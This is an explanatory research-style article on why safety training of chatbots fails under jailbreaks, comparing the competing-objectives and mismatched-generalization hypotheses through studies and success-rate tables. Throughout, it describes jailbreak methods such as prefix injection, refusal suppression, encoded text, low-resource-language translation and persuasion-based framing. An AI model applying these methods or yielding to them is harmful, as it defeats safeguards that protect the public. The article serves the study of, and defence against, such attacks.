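# Black-box explanations of why safety training fails under jailbreaks

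## Safety training, jailbreaks and what an outside researcher can see

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions but refuse some. A jailbreak is a changed version of a refused request that gets an on-topic answer. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have trained models against them ever since but have not eliminated them.

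It is easy to show that safety training fails but harder to explain why, partly because the companies that own the strongest models mostly let outsiders do little more than send text and read the output. Since 2023, researchers working under those conditions have relied on two hypotheses. The competing objectives hypothesis is that a jailbreak works by making refusal conflict with the model's other training goals. The mismatched generalization hypothesis is that a jailbreak works on inputs that the model can handle but its safety training doesn't cover. Both are claims about how developers train these models, so this section starts with that training.

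### From predicting text to refusing

Readers can follow one mild request, "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?", through most of the training process in OpenAI's early papers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave this request to GPT-3, which had been through only the first stage of training, and to InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after two more stages.

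The first stage is pretraining. The model processes a very large and varied body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The procedure doesn't reward useful responses. GPT-3 treated the shoplifting question as one line of a list and continued the list with how to get away with murder and how to get an ex-girlfriend back. This is a reasonable guess at what might follow such a line on a web page, but it is neither an answer nor a refusal.

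Instruction tuning comes next. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. A model trained this way will tend to treat the shoplifting question as a request to fulfil.

Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score, such that the gap between two scores predicts the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to raise the average of this quantity:

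r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + γ · log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y the chatbot's response and r the reward model's score. π is the probability the chatbot assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability the instruction-tuned version assigned to it before this stage began. The second term penalises the chatbot for drifting from that earlier version. The third rewards it for still predicting z, a passage of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added the third term because the chatbot's scores on several standard language tests had dropped without it. So part of the objective rewards the model for staying as it was even while the developer trains in new behaviour, and the argument for competing objectives depends heavily on this.

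InstructGPT answered the shoplifting question with a paragraph of practical advice. This is unsurprising, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. They called the resulting compliance perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. In its public announcement of the work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, and that models would have to learn to refuse.

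From here on, "safety training" means refusal training, a later stage of training meant to make a model refuse certain kinds of request. OpenAI described its version in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort the chatbot's responses into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The chatbot earned reward for refusing harmful requests. For the shoplifting question, this procedure would favor a short, polite refusal over the paragraph of advice.

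Rewarding refusal alone would lead to overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. An early version of GPT-4, for example, refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse those. A plausible rewrite of the shoplifting question would ask how grocery stores catch thieves. The later OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how to calculate the reward in such a scheme. The developer adds a safety score to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

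By OpenAI's own measure, safety training worked fairly well. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also hired people to try to get around the refusals and had trained on the results, but it conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that jailbreaks remained.

The training stages differ greatly in how much computation they use. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), while instruction tuning took 4.9 and the RLHF stage took 60. OpenAI concluded that later training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model gained in pretraining. The later data is also narrower. More than 96% of the InstructGPT training data was English, and OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4's safety measures mostly in English. Yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions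 about computer code, both of which were rare in its later training. The question behind mismatched generalization is whether refusal spreads as far beyond its training examples as instruction-following did. In 2023, OpenAI reported only "some evidence" that its safety measures carried over to other languages.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which named both hypotheses, also gives a workable definition of a successful jailbreak. It starts from a prompt P that a model is trained to refuse. An attack submits a modified prompt P′ and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. In the paper's running example, GPT-4 refused to say what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign but answered a modified version of the question.

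Jailbreaks differ from the adversarial inputs studied in older work, where an attacker alters a photograph slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Someone using a jailbreak wants the model to do something it can already do well, and the model's only failure is that it doesn't refuse.

Researchers use a judge to decide whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for apologetic phrases, or another language model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the number of harmful requests that the judge marks as jailbroken, divided by the number of requests in the test set.

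That definition doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets. If a researcher makes five attempts at each of ten requests and exactly one attempt works for each, the success rate is 20% averaged over all attempts, but 100% if a request counts as broken once any attempt works. Researchers use both conventions. Judges also make mistakes, counting some failed attempts as successes and some successful ones as failures.

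### What an outsider can reach

"Black-box access" sounds like a single condition, but people who study a model from outside can have quite different things in their hands.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can show about a failed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | One conversation at a time, with the company's own standing instructions and filters in place | Whether a particular rewording gets through |
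| Programming interface | Thousands of automated queries, often with control over the standing instructions and the randomness of replies | How often a kind of rewording gets through, compared with controls |
| Fine-tuning service | Further training of the company's model on the researcher's own examples, without a view of the weights | Whether added examples strengthen or weaken refusal |
| Token probabilities | The probability behind each word fragment of the output | How close a refusal was to becoming an answer |
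| Weights | The model itself, including the internal activations it computes on the way to an output | Which internal computations refusal depends on |
| Training data | The text and examples that shaped the model | Whether safety training covered a kind of input at all |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into levels. Black-box access means querying a model and reading its output. Grey-box access includes token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, and white-box access includes all activations and gradients. The typical outside researcher has only black-box access. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models at that time were closed and could only be queried, though they sometimes returned token probabilities as well.

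Researchers disagree about how to classify access to training data. Charnock and colleagues put it on a separate scale of "model information". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) groups it with documentation and source code as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. The distinction matters for jailbreaks because mismatched generalization is a claim about what safety training left out, and a researcher can have all of a model's weights and still not know what that was. The refusal dataset would settle the question, but Charnock and colleagues list it only under their fullest level of disclosure.

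Black-box access here means being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its weights, internal activations or training data. Wei and colleagues used nearly the same definition. They collected their data through the companies' APIs, but assumed a somewhat more restricted attacker, who uses a chat window and cannot change the system prompt or edit the conversation history.

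### The 2023 Berkeley study

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Because a company can update a model behind its interface without notice, they collected each model's data within a six-day window in April and May 2023 and shuffled the order of the queries. They also turned off the randomness in the models' replies.

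They tried 30 methods, including the unaltered request as a baseline and several weakened versions of other methods as controls. The rest included single techniques (such as a constraint on style or an encoding of the text), combinations of these, and popular role-play prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks. Two methods used a language model to help disguise the request.

The requests came in two sets. The curated set had 32. It included all the harmful examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which made up half the set, and the researchers adapted the other half from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by having people attack its models. This was a sensible choice because the developers themselves regarded these requests as harmful and had used such examples in safety training. The second set had 317 requests. GPT-4 wrote them in imitation of the curated requests, and the researchers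 then removed duplicates and anything that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data. The set can fairly be called "held-out" because nobody tuned an attack to it, but it was modeled on the first set and is hardly an independent sample of what people ask.

The researchers labelled every response by hand, 2,970 for the curated set and 2,536 for the held-out set. They labelled a response "Good Bot" if it refused the harmful part of the request, and "Bad Bot" if it did not refuse and was both harmful and on topic. Everything else was "Unclear", including garbled output and answers that changed to a harmless subject. They did not grade harmful answers for accuracy, though many seemed accurate to them.

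Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 curated requests and Claude answered none. Every curated request succeeded with at least one jailbreak method on each of the three models. On the held-out requests, at least one method worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Counting a success whenever at least one method works is generous, but it doesn't account for most of the success rate. The best single method succeeded on 94% of the curated requests with GPT-4, and another reached 84% with Claude. Wei and colleagues ran only the three strongest methods on the held-out set, and one of these, a role-play prompt, failed on Claude every time, so the 99% came from the other two.

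The headline figures provide less evidence about the two hypotheses than one might expect, because the strongest methods, apart from the role-play prompt, combined several techniques from both. It is unclear from their success which technique mattered or why. Evidence for either hypothesis has to come from the simpler methods and their controls, which had much lower success rates.

The figures are also out of date, because the developers have retired these models and some of the methods now work far less well. The role-play prompt just mentioned worked on 75% of the curated requests with GPT-4. Luo and Han tried it and two similar prompts on the later models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 100 harmful requests and five queries for each, and no prompt succeeded on more than one request on either model. Another method, which disguises the request as a different sort of task, succeeded on 98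 of the 100 requests on GPT-4o and 60 on Claude Sonnet 4, though it was allowed 36 queries per request rather than five. Luo and Han still give the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as the root of the problem.

### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation of why safety training fails should let researchers predict which new inputs will cause failures, identify a cause in training, and work out what change would repair the failure. A phrase like "competing objectives" can seem explanatory while helping very little with these tasks.

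Researchers have to predict whether a jailbreak will work before trying it, because once one has worked, they can always find some training goal that it set against refusal. Wei and colleagues used their two ideas to construct new methods, and the best of these beat the popular ones from the sharing site. This is real evidence for their ideas, but it is rather one-sided. A good theory should also let researchers predict which inputs will fail, and many of the 30 methods did poorly.

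Saying that training caused a jailbreak to work means claiming that the model would have refused if it had been trained on different data or with a different objective. Wei and colleagues said that their failure modes "can be traced down to the level of data and training", but they could not do this for GPT-4 or Claude, whose training is secret, and they acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. An account can yield correct predictions without identifying a cause in training. For example, someone who has learned by trial and error that a certain way of disguising a request gets past every chatbot can predict that it will work again without knowing what went wrong in training.

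Developers care most about whether an explanation helps them fix failures, and black-box work has a poor reputation for this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats the complaint that black-box evaluations give only "limited insights to help address failures". The Berkeley study made proposals but did not test them. It argued that larger models and more data alone would not be enough, that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard.

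Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four role-play prompts that the researchers tried on it never worked, and the fourth worked on 9% of the curated requests. Claude even refused a harmless question about unicorns when it was wrapped in one of those prompts. The protection was still incomplete, because for each of the 32 curated requests, at least one of the study's methods worked.

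## Competing objectives: when other training goals work against refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed that some jailbreaks work because of what developers reward during training. On this account, a model could learn everything its developers meant to teach it and still comply with a jailbreak, so Anthropic may not be able to prevent these jailbreaks just by closing the gaps in Claude's protection.

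Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible. For example, a polite refusal of the shoplifting question is plausible text, and it breaks no instruction except the request itself. But a user can write a prompt that forces a choice between a harmful answer and a response that pretraining and instruction-following heavily penalise. Wei and colleagues define competing objectives by prompts of this kind. If the penalty for refusing such a prompt is larger than the penalty for complying, a well-trained model will tend to comply.

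Calling refusal "costly" on some prompt means that training made refusals improbable in similar contexts because they scored badly there. A deployed chatbot is no longer being penalised for anything, because its training is over and it just produces probable text. The claim is therefore a hypothesis about the model's training, which an outsider has to infer from its present behaviour.

Wei and colleagues built two kinds of jailbreak to illustrate competing objectives. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its response with a cheerful acceptance. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction to open with a certain phrase looks harmless, so the model tends to obey. In the ordinary text used for pretraining, someone who has just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuses in the next sentence, so the model then tends to continue with an answer. Refusal suppression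 tells the model not to use the usual language of refusals, such as apologies and disclaimers. Following these rules makes the model less likely to open with a typical refusal and more likely to start answering. Once it has started, pretraining again makes it tend to continue.

### The conflict in the training objective

Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which they said GPT-4 builds on. That objective has three terms: the reward model's score, a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model (the reference model), and a bonus for still predicting pretraining text. All three can work against refusal. If the reward depends partly on helpfulness, a refusal can score lower for ignoring the user's harmless instructions. The penalty discourages any response that the reference model would rarely give. The pretraining bonus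 preserves the model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken.

From this they concluded that the root cause was probably the objective itself. But they described the penalty as a distance from the base model, whereas InstructGPT's reference model had already been instruction-tuned. The difference matters because the penalty opposes refusal only where the reference model tends to comply. InstructGPT's reference model probably did, since its training put helpfulness first. If a developer includes plenty of refusals in the instruction-tuning examples, the same penalty will help keep the model refusing. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4 for outsiders to know whether the penalty worked for or against refusal there.

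It is possible to calculate how much the penalty could matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a known result for an objective that has the reward and the penalty but no pretraining term. The best possible model gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model's probability, r the reward, β the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Now suppose that only two responses exist, complying and refusing. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x):

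odds of complying = reference odds × exp[(r_comply − r_refuse) / β]

In an invented example, refusing earns more reward than complying, and the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing, divided by β, is −4. Since exp(−4) is about 0.018, training divides the odds of complying by about 55. If the reference model was equally likely to comply or refuse, the trained model complies about 2% of the time, which looks like successful safety training. If someone then rewords the request so that the reference model would comply 200 times for every refusal, the odds that the trained model complies rise to about 3.7 to 1, or about 79% of the time, even though the reward for refusing hasn't changed.

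A prompt can also change the reward. Suppose the user adds rules about wording that a normal refusal would break, so a refusal gets a lower reward. If the scaled reward difference shrinks from −4 to −1, a model whose reference had even odds of complying goes from complying 2% of the time to 27%. Prefix injection seems to change mainly the reference odds and refusal suppression mainly the reward, although each probably does some of both.

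To reduce compliance, developers could reward refusal more or weaken the penalty. Bringing compliance on the 200-to-1 prompt back down to 2% would require a scaled difference of about −9.3. Halving β would give −8 and leave compliance at about 6%. But developers use the penalty to keep the model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and to stop it from collapsing into a few high-scoring responses, such as refusing every request.

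The toy model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions pose problems for the hypothesis. It gives the ideal solution for each prompt separately, as though training had covered every prompt perfectly. Real training covers a limited set of prompts and stops well short of the ideal. If nobody at the company had thought of a jailbreak, training never computed a reward for it, and the model's response depends on how well its training on other prompts generalizes. That case is closer to mismatched generalization than to competing objectives. The toy model also treats the response as a single choice, but a chatbot produces it a word or so at a time, and each word changes the odds of the next. Finally, it omits the pretraining term, which part of the argument depends on.

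The reference odds are a free parameter that outsiders can't measure for GPT-4 or Claude, so after any successful jailbreak, they can pick odds that would have produced it. The calculation therefore shows that competition could cause jailbreaks even in a perfectly trained model, but not whether it caused any particular one.

### The 2023 controls

To get evidence about real models, Wei and colleagues compared each simple jailbreak with a control that kept its form but changed its content, using the same 32 curated requests for both. They reported rates, but counts are easier to judge with so few requests.

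| Instruction added to the request | Harmful answers from GPT-4, of 32 | Harmful answers from Claude v1.3, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Begin with an agreeable opening | 7 | 0 |
| Begin with a neutral greeting | 2 | 0 |
| Avoid the usual language of refusals | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0 | 0 |
| Use no long words | 7 | 8 |

With GPT-4, an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests and a neutral one on 6%. The rules against refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, and their inverted form, which told the model, for example, to consider apologising, succeeded on none. With Claude, the rules succeeded on 16% and their inverted form on none, and neither opening succeeded on any request.

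These controls rule out the explanation that any extra instruction is enough to distract the model from refusing. The neutral greeting is also an instruction about how to begin, and it also sets the model's first words if the model obeys, so it should have worked nearly as well. The effect seems to depend on whether a refusal would read naturally after the opening, as the hypothesis predicts.

However, the gap between the two openings is only five requests. Because both prompts used the same requests, the appropriate significance test depends on how many requests succeeded under both. Across the possible overlaps, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction, if the wording made no difference, is between 6% and 18%, so chance could explain it. The gap of eight against none for the rules on GPT-4 is much harder to attribute to chance, since the corresponding probability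 is under 1%. For the gap of five against none on Claude, it is about 6%.

The inverted rules are also a weaker control than they seem. A rule telling the model to consider apologising encourages refusal, so the experiment compares rules that discourage refusal with rules that encourage it. GPT-4 had answered only one of the unaltered requests, so the zero under the inverted rules is barely different from the result with no added rules. Rules that were equally long and detailed but unrelated to refusal would have been more informative.

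The ban on long words comes closest to that, since it doesn't mention refusal at all, and it succeeded on seven requests with GPT-4 and eight with Claude. Wei and colleagues explained this by the professional style of the models' refusals, which are hard to write without long words. This is plausible, but it raises a problem for the claim that such prompts force a choice, because a model could follow the rule and still refuse in short words. It could also open with an agreeable phrase and then refuse. The prompts penalise the refusals that models usually produce, but not all refusals. If the model complies because it has learned only one way to refuse, the fault might lie in narrow safety training rather than in a conflict between its goals.

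Claude's zeros for the required openings are also a problem for the hypothesis. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to predict text, follow instructions and refuse, just as OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the required opening should have put these goals in conflict in both models. Perhaps Anthropic had trained Claude against this trick, or had given refusal more weight. Either would fit the hypothesis, but nobody could have used it to predict the zeros.

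### Persuasion

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of controlled comparisons, based on social psychology. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated substances. All three models had reasoning switched on, meaning that they generated a stretch of deliberation before answering. The study tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its co-authors. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control that did not, meant to match in length, tone and context. They used six substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, prompt and substance, for a total of 126,000.

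Compliance rose from 35.3% under the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. Another language model graded the responses as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with two human raters' grades. The rates for each principle combine results from all three models and six substances.

| Principle | What the prompt added | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model has already answered | 47% | 83% |
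| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A statement that others commonly ask for such help | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A hint that time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Reciprocity | A favor to the model | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) had found a larger rise, from about 33% to 72%, in a preliminary study of the older GPT-4o mini, so the newer models were more resistant but still susceptible. Sometimes a model even identified the attempt at persuasion in its written reasoning.

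The starting point is high partly because the researchers ran a pilot and kept substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A little persuasion can change the outcome of borderline requests like these, and the results don't measure how well flattery would work on requests that models always refuse.

All the controls made the same requests of the same models, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the neutral wording. That 38-point spread is slightly larger than the effect of commitment, the strongest principle. The matched design keeps the comparison within each pair valid, but much of the variation in compliance evidently comes from something other than persuasion in any recognisable sense. Commitment also differs in kind from the other principles. In the published example, the control is the bare request, while the persuasive version adds an earlier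 exchange in which the model has already helped with something similar.

Meincke and colleagues wrote that they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their most plausible explanation is that models learn social patterns from the human text used for pretraining, in which people defer to experts, return favors and go easier on their own group, and that human raters later reward responses that feel polite and cooperative.

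Described that way, social pressure makes both pretraining and human feedback work against refusal. In the toy model, a request from a relative would raise the reference odds, and a refusal that seems cold would earn a lower reward. This isn't enough to meet Wei and colleagues' definition of competing objectives, which requires the prompt to make refusal heavily penalised. A request from one's sister doesn't do that, because a courteous refusal would follow every instruction in the prompt and read naturally. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) lists persuasive framing and competing training objectives as separate things for a jailbreak to exploit, and for most of the seven principles this seems the better classification.

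Another possibility is that the added context changes what the model should do. Developers want some requests answered for some people. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes a small test of this with 24 requests that could have innocent or harmful purposes, such as getting into a locked phone. A small open model refused 71% of them when the context was harmful, 62% with no context and 33% when it was benign. A model that behaves like this is drawing distinctions that its developers would probably approve of, if clumsily, and no goals need be in conflict. This might explain part of the effect of authority, since a famous chemist plausibly has a legitimate reason to ask about chemistry. It is a poor explanation for unity. Being someone's sister gives a person no better claim to a drug recipe, and yet unity raised compliance by 22 points and authority by only 10. (Meincke and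 colleagues warn that the sizes depend heavily on how they worded each prompt, so one shouldn't lean on the comparison too much.)

If models pick up these patterns from human text, they should pick up other human patterns too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested one that psychologists have documented for fifty years, in which people who have just refused a large request become more likely to grant a smaller one. Jordan put 60 questions to nine models, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, either directly or after the model had refused a more extreme version. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. But compliance fell by 15.5 points on GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 on Gemini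 3.1 Pro, and the remaining two models showed no clear change.

These companies presumably pretrain on broadly similar human text, so that text alone can't easily explain why a technique works on one company's best model and backfires on another's. The difference more likely comes from later training. Jordan thinks that models try to stay consistent with what they have already said in the conversation, and that the result depends on how much the earlier refusal ruled out. Consistency would also explain commitment's strong effect in the other study, where the model's previous answer was helpful. Prefix injection relies on the same tendency to continue a text in the direction it has taken. Of the seven principles, commitment is the most plausible case of competing objectives. However, Jordan asked only for opinions, and the technique produced no significant gain on refused requests from public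 test sets.

### Does sensitivity to wording reveal a conflict?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they involve competing objectives. The experiments show that changing some words changes how often the model refuses, but not that two objectives inside the model conflicted and one prevailed. The model might instead have a crude association between certain contexts and refusal, which an agreeable opening or a friendly tone breaks. It would then produce the same results without any conflict between objectives.

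The controls partly answer this. Wei and colleagues reasoned from the training goals to predict which kinds of opening should work and which should not, and the results on GPT-4 went in the predicted direction. It would be something of a coincidence if a mere association broke in the predicted places. Still, someone could make the same prediction from the fact that refusals rarely follow an enthusiastic yes in text, without believing that refusal and instruction-following compete.

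Some evidence from open models suggests that a jailbreak can leave a model's recognition of harm intact, as one would expect if refusal were outweighed rather than never triggered. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a test on 15 of the requests above that the model had refused without context and that its internal activations placed on the harmful side. When the experimenters wrote the opening of the response themselves, refusals fell from all 15 to none. The model had no instruction to obey here, so the existing text was apparently enough to prevent refusal. But the test was exploratory, and the result would be the same if the model's first few words determined whether it refused. Researchers with access to weights have looked for the competition between objectives directly, for instance in the components that direct a model's attention to different parts of a prompt.

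A more direct test keeps the prompts fixed and changes the training goals. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) did roughly this with an open model in *Mission Impossible*, and argued that the penalty for departing from the reference model is "exactly the problem". In the formula above, the trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a positive number. Training can therefore make a harmful answer rare, but not impossible if the reference model could give it, and an attacker only needs a prompt that makes it more likely.

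Their remedy changes the penalty for harmful prompts only. It compares the model with the reference model's response to a safer version of the prompt, rather than to the prompt itself. The researchers made the safer version by adding a reminder about ethical standards. In the toy model, this lowers the reference odds and leaves the reward unchanged. They trained one copy of the model with each penalty and tried the same attacks on both. With the altered penalty, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model's score on a standard conversation test was slightly lower, at 6.6 against 6.8. Safety got worse when the researchers added the reminder to harmless prompts as well, so the benefit depended on treating harmful prompts differently.

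This is better evidence than any comparison of wordings, because the attacks stayed the same and only the training changed. The result also went in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But most of the successful attacks still worked. The altered penalty can also be described as extra safety training, since it pulls the model towards the responses of a reference model that has just been reminded to behave. And ordinary training had barely made this model safer on the first set of requests, where it reduced the average success rate by only about 2.5 points, compared with almost 12 on the second set.

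The improvement for each type of request is less encouraging than the average. If the penalty causes jailbreaks by competing with refusal, reducing its influence should help most against attacks that exploit the competition, and only a little against unaltered requests. On the first set, the success rate of unaltered requests fell by 4 points, from 27.5% to 23.5%. The rate fell by about 6 points for jailbreaks written by people, which narrowly fits the prediction, but by less than 2 points for requests reworded to be persuasive.

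## Mismatched generalization: when abilities reach further than safety training

The other hypothesis that Wei and colleagues proposed is mismatched generalization. Generalization is how a model behaves on inputs that differ from its training examples. Under this hypothesis, a model has learned to do tasks across a wider range of inputs than it has learned to refuse them. This doesn't require any conflict between the model's goals.

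### Two sets of inputs

Let A be the set of inputs that a model can understand and give a relevant answer to. Let S be the set of inputs on which its safety training holds, so that it refuses if the request is harmful. According to the hypothesis, the vulnerable inputs are those in A but outside S. Inputs outside A are trivially safe because the model can't give a relevant answer to them.

A modern chatbot understands the shoplifting question in plain English and has learned to refuse it. It can't understand the question in a language it has never seen. The dangerous case is a language that the chatbot reads fairly well but hasn't learned to refuse in.

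A developer can't write out every version of every harmful request, so safety training works only if refusal spreads from the training examples to other inputs. S consists of those examples and the other inputs refusal spreads to. Outsiders can find the edge of S only by testing inputs.

Wei and colleagues argue that because pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and far more varied data, a model picks up many abilities that the safety examples never cover. Instruction following carries over to these abilities but refusal doesn't, so the model answers instead of refusing.

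The claim about the data is undisputed, but the asymmetry between following and refusing is harder to justify, because models learn both late in training and from fairly narrow data. Instruction-following carried over to French in InstructGPT, so the account needs to explain why refusal wouldn't carry over just as well. One plausible answer is that a chatbot complies by default and refuses only when something in the request triggers a refusal. If an unfamiliar form weakens that trigger, the model complies. On this view, the failure comes from both the narrow data and the default of compliance. A model that refused whenever an input looked unfamiliar could have had equally narrow safety training, but it would overrefuse instead.

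### Encoded text

Wei and colleagues' main example uses a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits few people can read. They encoded each of their 32 curated requests and asked for the reply in the same encoding. They thought large models had probably learned the encoding from pretraining text, while safety training probably included no text this unnatural. They also tested versions that encoded only the request or only the reply.

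| What was encoded | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 / 31 / 0 | 1 / 30 / 1 | 0 / 32 / 0 |
| Request and reply | 1 / 2 / 29 | 11 / 21 / 0 | 12 / 18 / 2 |
| Request only | 0 / 17 / 15 | 3 / 28 / 1 | 0 / 31 / 1 |
| Reply only | 0 / 3 / 29 | 2 / 30 / 0 | 1 / 30 / 1 |

Each cell gives the number of harmful answers, refusals and unclear responses, worked out from the published rates.

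With both request and reply encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and none of its responses were unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless encoded request, which suggests that it couldn't use the encoding at all. So the weaker model was outside A, and the stronger model's extra ability came with a new vulnerability. (Wei and colleagues drew a broader conclusion about scale from this comparison.)

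The harmless request is valuable because it lets us measure A without relying on any jailbreak. The experiment has no comparable way to measure S.

GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 encoded requests, which the hypothesis does not easily explain. If its safety training contained nothing like these requests, refusal still generalized to about two thirds of them. In that case, the edge of S must depend on the particular request as well as its form, and calling encoded text "outside safety training" is too simple.

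The results when only one part was encoded fit the explanation even less well. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request but not the reply, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three requests, compared with one for plain English, and Claude gave none. The input was just as strange as before, so a strange input can't have been enough without an encoded reply. Wei and colleagues inferred that what a model has already written of its reply helps determine whether it refuses, and noted that prefix injection exploits the same property. To fit these results, S has to be a set of whole texts, including the model's reply so far, rather than a set of prompts. The results also suggest that the standard example of mismatched generalization is not purely a case of it.

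Other disguises had mixed results. With a simple letter-substitution cipher, only 12 of GPT-4's 32 responses were clear, and five of those were harmful. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking characters, GPT-4 refused 27 requests and answered three. GPT-4 could evidently read this text, and its safety training mostly worked on it too.

### Languages with little training data

Translation is a better test than encoding because the amount of training text available varies by degrees across languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its responses back into English, and labelled them by hand as Wei and colleagues had. Four of the languages were "low-resource", meaning that little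 text or other data exists for them.

The last column below is a calculation from the published figures. It leaves out unclear responses and gives the harmful share of the rest.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
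| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure is 79%, the share of requests on which at least one of four low-resource languages succeeded. Counted the same way, the share was 22% for the four languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% for the four with the most, so the counting method doesn't explain the large gap between groups.

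If an unclear response means that the model didn't understand the request, the attack success rate is a product:

success rate = share understood × share of those not refused

For Zulu this is 0.70 × 0.76, or 53%. The first factor measures A and the second measures how much of A lies outside S. Hmong had a much lower success rate than Zulu because GPT-4 gave few clear responses in Hmong. When it did give one, it almost always complied.

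The hypothesis therefore predicts that as a model learns more of a language, attacks will first become more successful, because the model starts to understand the requests, and then less successful, because refusal starts to carry over. The table roughly fits this prediction, with Zulu near the peak and Italian well past it. But the "unclear" label measures understanding only approximately. Yong and colleagues applied it to garbled output and to responses that merely translated the request or misread it, for example by taking a computer script for a play script. Some of those errors may come from Google's translation rather than from GPT-4.

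Yong and colleagues considered their results a case of mismatched generalization. They cautioned that they had shown how the attack works but not why, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

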